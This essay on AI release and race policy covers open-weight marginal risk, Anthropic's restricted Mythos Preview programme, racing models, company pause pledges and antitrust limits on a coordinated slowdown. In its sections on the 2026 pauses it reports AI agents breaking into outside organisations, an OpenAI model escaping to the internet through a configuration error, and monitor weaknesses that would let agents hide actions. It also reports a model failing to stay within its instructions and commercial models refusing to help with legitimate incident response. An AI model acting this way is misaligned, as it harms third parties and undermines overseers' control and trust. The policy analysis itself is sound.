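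## Whom does withholding a model delay?

A company that withholds a dangerous model delays only the people who can't get the same ability elsewhere. This is useful if most of them are criminals, but it can do harm if most are programmers who would have used the model to fix the flaws that criminals exploit.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use the term marginal risk for the danger that an open-weight model adds to what people could already do with search engines, older software or closed models. A model that repeats facts about a pathogen adds very little if Wikipedia has the same facts. They propose six steps for assessing marginal risk:

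1. Name the threat, including who would attack and with what resources.
2. Estimate how large the risk is without open-weight models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They then tried the method on two threats. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because free image models had made such pictures easy for amateurs to produce and had already harmed people. They judged the risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had used other tools to find flaws for years and the researchers knew of nobody who had managed it with an open-weight model.

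The second judgment is now out of date, since the open-weight model GLM-5.3 can turn published security fixes into working attacks. But Kapoor and colleagues had said that this judgment depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools. Whether withholding a model preserves that advantage depends on how quickly attackers and defenders can each find a substitute.

### Three groups with different substitutes

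Commey turned this question into a mathematical model in a single-author preprint of 2026. It has three groups of people:

- Well-resourced adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals. They can steal weights, distil a closed model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model.
- Ordinary defenders, such as small companies and the volunteers who maintain free software. They often lack these routes.
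- Opportunistic attackers, who have little money or skill and mostly use whatever is public. They have almost no substitutes.

Commey assumes that each group gets a substitute at a random time, and that its chance of getting one in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has already waited. If a group gets substitutes at a rate of λ per year, its average wait is 1 ÷ λ years. When a group has several routes to a substitute, their rates are added together. The baseline rate is 0.95 a year for the adversaries, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and 0.70 a year for the defenders, an average wait of about 1.43 years.

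The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is then e^(−λ*t*). If the developer publishes the weights, everyone's chance of access becomes 1, so release adds e^(−λ*t*) to a group's chance of access. After one year, this is e^(−0.95), or about 0.39, for the adversaries and e^(−0.70), or about 0.50, for the defenders.

| Time since the decision | Added for adversaries | Added for defenders | Added for opportunists |
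|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 | Nearly 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | Nearly 1 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | Nearly 1 |
| 3 years | 0.06 | 0.12 | Nearly 1 |

Releasing a model helps the adversaries less than it helps the defenders, because more of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. This is true at any date, as long as the adversaries find substitutes faster. But the opportunists gain the most, because they would otherwise have had nothing.

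Nobody has measured these rates, and Commey chose them only to illustrate the calculation. The calculation also treats the groups' waiting times as independent, but the most important substitute is often another developer's open-weight model, which reaches all three groups on the same day. If followers publish comparable weights within four to seven months, as they recently have, the opportunists don't wait years either. The last column is therefore realistic only if every developer of a comparable model withholds its weights.

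### Why this doesn't settle whether to release

Release can be a bad idea even when defenders have a greater chance of access, because how useful or harmful access is depends on who has it. In Commey's baseline, the capability is worth 1.10 to an adversary and 0.95 to a defender. Multiplying these by the one-year figures gives almost equal gains of 0.43 for the adversary and 0.47 for the defender. A model that was much better at attack than at defence could easily make the adversary's gain larger.

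A full comparison also has to include the harm done by opportunists, the drawback of never being able to recall the weights, and benefits such as privacy and competition. Commey took all of these into account when comparing four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy came out best under some of them.

| Policy | When it tends to be best | Share of combinations in which it was best |
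|---|---|---|
| Controlled access through the developer's servers | Opportunists would do severe harm, and adversaries find substitutes slowly | 18% |
| Selected defenders first, then public weights | Opportunists would do a good deal of harm, but wide defensive use is valuable | 31% |
| Public weights with safeguards | Opportunists would do moderate harm | 44% |
| Public weights with minimal restrictions | Opportunists would do very little harm | 7% |

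These shares aren't probabilities. Controlled access was best in 32% of combinations when Commey allowed the assumptions to vary more widely, but in only 8% when they varied less. At the baseline, giving defenders the model first narrowly beat publishing it at once with safeguards.

The safeguards matter even though a skilled user can remove them, because many casual users won't. Commey's baseline assumes that they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make legitimate work 13% less effective. Both numbers are guesses, but developers could test each one, which would be more useful than arguing about whether removable safeguards have any value.

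Withholding a model does not delay a hostile state that already has an equally good one. It may still keep the model's abilities from opportunists, but it also denies defenders a tool.

### Will defenders finish in time?

Giving defenders the model first helps only if they use the time. Commey counts early access as a success if the chosen defenders have their protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute for the model and before the public release.

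Suppose the defenders finish at a rate of μ a year, and the period lasts τ years. The chance that they finish in a very short interval d*t* around time *t* is μe^(−μ*t*)d*t*. The chance that the adversary still has nothing at that time is e^(−λ*t*). Multiplying the two and adding up the results from the start of the period to its end gives the chance of success:

*P* = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

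The first part is the chance that the defenders would beat the adversary if the period never ended. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the period ends.

With a deployment rate of 2 a year, an adversary rate of 0.95 and a period of six months, the first part is about 0.68 and the second about 0.77, so the chance of success is about 52%. The adversary has a 25% chance of finding a substitute first, and there is a 23% chance that neither side has finished when the weights become public.

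| Deployment rate | Six-month period | One-year period | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a year | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 2 a year | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 4 a year | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Doubling the length of the period raises the chance from 0.52 to 0.64, but doubling the speed of deployment raises it to 0.74. Time beyond a year adds very little, because by then the adversary has probably found another way. A developer may therefore help defenders more by paying people to fix and update software than by withholding the model for longer.

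The formula treats all defenders as one group that is either protected or not. In practice, protection is partial, since a hospital that updates its software benefits even if the hospital next door doesn't.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the general public. The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme through which selected defenders could use the model.

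The first users were 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised free use worth up to $100 million and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care.

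In October Anthropic opened a wider scheme that let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its newer models. Mythos Preview itself was still not generally available in November, according to the Bloomberg journalists Ding and Anderson. Anthropic never published the weights, so it was expanding controlled access rather than moving towards an open release.

The partners fixed their own software fairly quickly. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. About 200 organisations is a small number, but some of them make software that billions of people use.

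Open-source software was much harder to fix because many of its maintainers are volunteers. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some asked the company to slow down. They were already dealing with many poor reports that others had written with AI, and each serious flaw that Mythos Preview found took about two weeks to fix.

The backlog then grew. By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) showed that the company had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects. To the company's knowledge, maintainers had fixed 629, or about one in eight, though they may have fixed others without announcing it.

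Outsiders were less impressed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a security company, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed, though it may not have covered the same set of flaws as Anthropic's total. It also found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The security specialist Bruce Schneier had complained in June that almost nothing was fixed and that Anthropic would not release the details, and his *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the data "fishy". Anthropic had good reason for some of this secrecy, because details of an unfixed flaw help attackers, but the secrecy also makes its claims hard to check.

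A fix protects users only after they install it. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company Tuskira that a large organisation has a fix running three to five months after a flaw is privately reported. That includes the time to write the fix, but the organisation also has to test it, because a fix can break a working system.

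These figures allow a rough guess at the deployment rate. If the average flaw on Anthropic's dashboard had been with its maintainers for three and a half months, fixing one in eight implies a rate of about 0.45 a year. That is slightly below the slowest rate in the table above, which gives a six-month period an 18% chance of success. The rate for the partners' own products would be much higher.

Lack of access to Mythos Preview was probably not the main obstacle for most defenders. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. They could act faster because they didn't have to wait for an outside volunteer. Wider access to a better model would have helped defenders find more flaws, but someone would still have had to repair them.

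### How long did the advantage last?

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos within six to 12 months. But according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Anthropic itself released a version of Mythos with extra safeguards to the public that same month, as Claude Fable 5, then disabled it because of a government order.

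The advantage was shorter for at least one skill. The Atlantic Council reported that in June, Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, and Epoch AI later found that this model could do something similar with Firefox for roughly $1,000. If the two tasks were comparable, defenders had about four months before attackers could download a model with this ability. GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models on broader hacking tests, so it had probably not caught up with Mythos Preview overall.

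Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai also carried out security reviews and told organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3. A developer can therefore give defenders a short head start even if it intends to release the weights.

### Permanent limits or time to adapt?

Anthropic treated the spread of Mythos Preview's abilities as a matter of time. Others think that governments should try to stop such abilities from reaching dangerous people at all. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this case in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. As Toner summarises it, their plan for nonproliferation has three parts:

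- Track advanced chips to limit where they go.
- Protect the weights of models that people could misuse.
- Build safeguards that make models less helpful to attackers.

This plan concerns terrorists and other malicious actors, and a separate one covers rivalry between great powers. The argument for it is that AI might help someone release a new disease or shut down vital infrastructure. Some people would certainly try, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions. If so, a defence that stops nine attacks out of ten isn't good enough, and it seems safer to keep the capability away from attackers.

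Toner agrees that the danger is real but rejects indefinite nonproliferation as the answer. She argues that, as in her uranium comparison, controls on a fixed AI capability would have to cover more and more people as its cost fell, making them less effective and more intrusive. She also criticises supporters of open-source AI who make this argument without addressing the danger that remains.

Her alternative is to use the adaptation buffer, the time before a frontier capability becomes widely available, to make society harder to hurt. She suggests preparing for hacking by training the operators of essential services, building the best models into defensive software and planning for recovery from large attacks. Her suggestions for disease include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens.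 She presents these as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in either field.

Toner supports limited restrictions if they lengthen the buffer. She values the usual delay between a closed frontier model and its open equivalent, and she wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities so that defenders can start earlier. Her argument also has stated exceptions:

- If AI advances very quickly, several new threats could arrive within a few years, and adaptation may fail.
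- Restrictions aimed at the frontier can still work. Export controls can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but they can limit who assembles the hundreds of thousands needed for a frontier model.
- The argument covers misuse by people. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

Some of the disagreement is about what "nonproliferation" means. Toner finds that many of its supporters, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time, which is close to what she wants. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang seem to mean a lasting barrier. How long the barrier will last affects what a government should pay for. Defences are a useful extra if it is permanent, but the whole purpose of a six-month barrier is to allow time to build them.

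The evidence since then favours Toner's view of how long barriers last, at least for software, but is less encouraging about whether people will use the time. The Mythos Preview programme had a clear warning, rich partners and flaws that programmers knew how to fix, but most of the reported open-source flaws were still not known to have been fixed after seven months.

Her approach is harder to apply to biology because a vaccine against many kinds of flu could take years to develop, far longer than any lag between models so far. Toner cited OpenAI's tests of its Deep Research system as evidence that the buffer for models that could help novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote. Open-weight models have since passed that system in general ability, so the buffer may have ended, except where developers removed the relevant knowledge. Screening DNA orders is more promising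 than waiting for vaccines because it can begin sooner and can stop an attacker whichever model gave the advice.

### Where do refused users go?

Restriction may also push people towards models that nobody supervises. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that this is likely when governments limit access without offering a supervised alternative. Users may turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers or smuggled chips, and regulators then see less of what they do. Gomes is particularly concerned about poorer countries, which can't train their own frontier models and would become more dependent on foreign cloud companies.

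The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff used public AI tools against the rules. The survey shows that people will break an employer's ban on a convenient product, but it doesn't show what they would do if a dangerous model were unavailable. Gomes also cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The smuggling shows that there was demand for the chips, but smuggling is slow and expensive, so export controls may still have reduced the total number that buyers obtained.

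A more direct example is from July, when Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2 after commercial models refused to analyse the attack on the company. They had to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker and could not wait for an exception. According to Commey, Hugging Face recommended that organisations keep a tested model on their own machines for work that hosted models reject. It did not conclude that commercial models should drop their safeguards.

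Commey also suggests an emergency mode for responders whom the provider has already identified, with records the provider can review afterwards. This would keep some legitimate users under supervision, and Anthropic's three levels of access move towards this. An emergency mode wouldn't help a small organisation that had never applied, or one that refused to send its private records to another company.

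The displacement argument is therefore strongest for defenders and other ordinary users. Determined attackers would look for an unsupervised model even if a supervised one were available, so better legal access does little to change what they do.

### Misuse of open-weight models in 2026

Attackers have used open-weight models to commit crimes. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

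The finding is serious, but it doesn't measure marginal risk. Hackers attacked organisations in many countries before DeepSeek existed, and the number of countries doesn't show how many of the attacks that used the model would have failed without it. CrowdStrike has some stake in the subject because it sells protection against attacks and is one of Anthropic's original partners, though that doesn't make the report wrong.

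The flaws that Anthropic found seem to have done less harm so far. By November, VulnCheck had identified 442 published flaws found by the company and knew of attackers exploiting only two. This could mean that the fixes came in time, that most of the flaws were not very useful to attackers, or that nobody had noticed other attacks.

Misuse of open-weight models is probably undercounted. The developer of a closed model can search its records for suspicious customers and publish the results, but the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with their own copies. Investigators therefore usually learn of misuse only if a victim discovers the attack and finds traces of the model.

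Some Chinese developers now try to reduce the danger before release. Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model in November, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that leaving attack material out of training is a cost-effective precaution but can't eliminate the risk. Omitting this material would probably delay opportunists more than state agencies, which can retrain a model or use a different one, and it could leave defenders with most of the abilities they need.

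## Can competing companies hold back of their own accord?

A company that slows down for safety takes on the disadvantages of the delay, while everyone shares the benefit, including rivals who may overtake it. Researchers have modelled this problem for more than a decade, and the companies' conduct since 2025 provides some evidence for testing the models.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The model assigns each team a random ability between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the winner's level of safety, and if it doesn't work,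 it causes a disaster. A winner that chose 0.6 therefore has a 40% chance of causing one.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *μ* and *e* are both 1, and nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety *s* by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it is now one point more likely to cause a disaster. For *n* teams, the gain and the cost balance when

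*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Here *s* is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *μ* = 1, so a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as it would by going from the weakest possible team to the strongest.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
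|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both increase the danger, as one would expect. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' abilities. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay in front. When everyone knows every team's ability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*, because at that point the runner-up no longer gains by cutting its own precautions. A leader with a big enough lead can therefore be completely safe and still stay in front, which is why full knowledge is less dangerous than partial knowledge when enmity is moderate.

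More teams can also reduce the danger in one case, when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. A larger field then makes it less likely that a weak team that takes big risks will win.

These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, teams compete for a single prize, each team chooses its level of safety once, everyone knows exactly how much risk they are taking, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real companies sell products along the way, several can prosper at once, and one that is behind can also cause harm.

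The result about information also assumes that each team acts alone. Companies that want to agree on precautions need to know whether the others are keeping the agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues mention that secrecy can make trust harder. But companies need to check their rivals' safety, not their ability, and an outside inspector could in principle confirm that a company is taking the precautions without revealing how capable it is.

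*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a newer model to estimate how much one company can achieve by slowing down alone. The model covers three companies during the period between AI that can automate programming and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies put half their compute into research, get through this period in 18 months, and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule on research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If only one company kept to the rule's pace, its rivals would reduce the share of compute they put into research from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve.

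Gan took the 75% from a worked example by a group of forecasters and assumed many of the other numbers. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule still cuts the risk to about 4%, but with a starting risk below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common rule's pace if they all published every discovery immediately, because none would gain by hurrying. This is compatible with the earlier model, in which companies may hurry when they know how far a rival has got but don't have its discoveries. In practice, the leading companies keep their best methods secret, and Gan's model leaves out the sales that pay for frontier research.

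### A game between two companies

A small game shows why expectations about rivals matter. Two companies each decide whether to pause or continue without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one company's payoff.

| | The other pauses | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| This company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| This company continues | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to pause or continue AI development. If its rival pauses, a company earns 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If its rival continues, it earns 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Each company does better by continuing whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because even a company that is certain its rival will pause does better by continuing.

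Now suppose a company that continues alone gets only 2, perhaps because customers distrust a company that ignores a danger its rival has stopped for. If *p* is the chance that the other company pauses, a company gets an average of 3*p* by pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, by continuing. Pausing is better when *p* is more than one half. Both companies may then pause, or both may continue, depending on what each expects the other to do.

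In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked with OpenAI at the time, identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. Each corresponds to one number in the game. The last column shows how confident a company must be that the other will pause, starting from the version in which continuing alone has a payoff of 2.

| Factor | Possible cause | Change in the game | Confidence needed |
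|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Inspectors confirm that the rival has paused | *p* rises | Still one half, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | Customers pay more for AI from a careful industry | Both pausing pays 4 instead of 3 | One third |
| Low exposure | Customers stay with a company that pauses alone | Pausing alone pays 0.5 instead of 0 | One third |
| Low advantage | Courts award damages against a company that rushes | Continuing alone pays 1 instead of 2 | One third |
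| Shared downside | An accident would bring harsh rules for everyone | Both continuing pays 0.5 instead of 1 | One third |

In the prisoner's dilemma, small changes like these are not enough. But a fine of 2 for any company that continues would reduce the 4 to 2 and the 1 to −1, making pausing better whatever the other company did. Askell and colleagues think regulation and liability explain why drug companies don't usually compete by skipping safety tests.

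Companies also face each other more than once, which makes it easier to hold back. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma every few months, and each promises to pause development until the other breaks the agreement, then to resume for good. A company that breaks the agreement gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round. Keeping it is worthwhile if each round counts at least a third as much as the one before. But the threat works only if the other company can detect the breach and still has time to respond. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round.

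People disagree about which version is more realistic. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that racing is the best choice whatever a rival does. It argues that racing also increases several dangers to the racer, that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but added to a risk borne by the person who made it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all helped to explain unsafe choices, so a taste for risk did not fully account for them. Because participants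 put only themselves at risk, the experiment left out the most worrying feature of AI races, which is that other people bear much of the danger.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AI of human-level generality first, OpenAI would stop competing with the project and start helping it. This unusually strong promise directly addressed the race to build such AI, but OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified.

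In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The revised policy allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

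In the game, this clause reduces OpenAI's risk, since a company that can respond to a careless rival doesn't have to accept a payoff of 0. That could make it easier to adopt strict rules. But if every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lead the others to relax their rules.

In its policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, and the promise did not depend on its rivals. Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The promise had some effect, because Anthropic added stronger protections against theft and misuse when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but the company never announced that it had stopped training a model because of it.

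The new condition closely matches the race model, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. It also makes the promise to pause weakest when competitors are close together, and several American companies now release models of similar strength within months of each other.

### The pauses of 2026

The companies did stop some training in 2026, but after accidents rather than under an agreement. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, said on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

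In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to look for other ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to *The Tribune*'s *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

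Outsiders could check only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, had carried out a pilot review earlier in the year and found further weaknesses. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses, but they had not verified the repairs.

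The eleven-day pause was short compared with the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, because an agent that breaks into other companies' computers can bring lawsuits and is hard to sell. The pause shows that a company will stop briefly to repair a fault that threatens its own business. It is less clear whether a company would stop for months over a danger that falls mainly on other people.

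OpenAI probably gave up more when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The decision, which the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September, followed internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its instructions. Customers would have been among the first to suffer from that fault. OpenAI also resumed training its best models three days after the report, so it held back a product while continuing to develop new capabilities.

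### From a letter to an accord

In a July statement, senior staff from several leading companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They asked the American government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research, but the statement did not commit their employers to anything.

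On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive made a similar case. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. He was worried that AI was speeding up the development of better AI, and he saw the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that developers could lose control of their agents. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises his plan:

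1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators continuing access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to unchecked development.
3. Democratic governments seek cooperation with authoritarian states where they can, although compliance would be hard to verify.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies, and the evaluators in that step could increase trust. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably. None of the three set a slower pace in their replies, and both Anthropic and Musk's company kept paying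 for or building more computing capacity.

Other responses showed little trust. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered that companies already have a strong reason to fix their models, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. His argument is reasonable for dangers to customers but not for dangers to everyone else. Chinese state media saw an attempt to hold China back, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* notes that Amodei's essay had mentioned widening the American lead. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax.

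The president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments with four layers: internal controls on models, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee.

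Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In the model, companies respond to better safety partly by racing faster. If all three raised the share of compute they use for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. That reduction would be well worth having, but with a common rule on research as well, the risk would fall to 4%.

The companies met officials on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. By the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance. These dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing. But each company hires its own auditor, and the accord doesn't require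 anyone to publish the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a giant loophole in the accord and asked who would audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, so stricter standards might bring it business.

Askell and colleagues contrast Responsible Care, a voluntary safety programme in the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. The institute has the better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real sanctions. No regulator with that power backs the accord.

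The table compares these cases by what they asked of the companies and what an outsider could confirm.

| Act of restraint | Cost to the company | Duration | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Stronger safeguards, but no announced halt to training | September 2023 to February 2026 | Mostly through the company's own reports |
| OpenAI's 2025 clause | None when adopted | No end date | OpenAI promised to announce any relaxation |
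| OpenAI's August pause | Delay to some training | Two weeks, somewhat longer for the largest run | Mostly through the company's own reports |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Delay to some riskier training | Several weeks | Mostly through the company's own reports |
| OpenAI's September pause | Delay to its best models | 11 days | In part, but nobody outside had verified the repairs |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost or delayed sales | No announced end | No |
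| Employees' statement | None | It made no commitment | There was nothing to check |
| Amodei's call and the replies | Access for evaluators | No end date | Yes, if evaluators get the access promised |
| White House accord | Auditors, staff and directors' time | No end date | Only as far as companies and auditors disclose |

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had already taken towards them.

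### Would an agreement be legal?

The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, restricts agreements between rivals that reduce what an industry produces. A promise by the leading AI companies to improve their products more slowly resembles such an agreement. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat it as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exceptions for joint research give only partial protection.

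Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this made the subscriptions less valuable. As evidence, they cite the employees' July statement and the executives' replies on 12 September. A court would have to decide whether those amount to an agreement.

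The Korea Times reports that the plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down by itself. The central difficulty with competition law is that it lets a company hold back alone, which always costs it money in the prisoner's dilemma, but puts at risk the joint restraint that would leave all the companies better off.

By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using the request as a pretext to build a cartel.

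Several officials thought an antitrust exemption unnecessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet any company with a concern. The department can also review a specific plan and tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge the plan. A 2014 policy already reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks.

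But these assurances mostly concern shared information and safety methods. Mondaq notes that the 2014 policy doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. Embedded evaluators probably need no exemption, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, but a joint limit on speed is much riskier.

Lawyers disagree about how much legal risk an agreement to slow down adds. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told Clubic that the companies had harmed their own case by talking about slowing down. He said they could have agreed on safety tests, which would have delayed releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, so the law should allow an agreement that prevents one.

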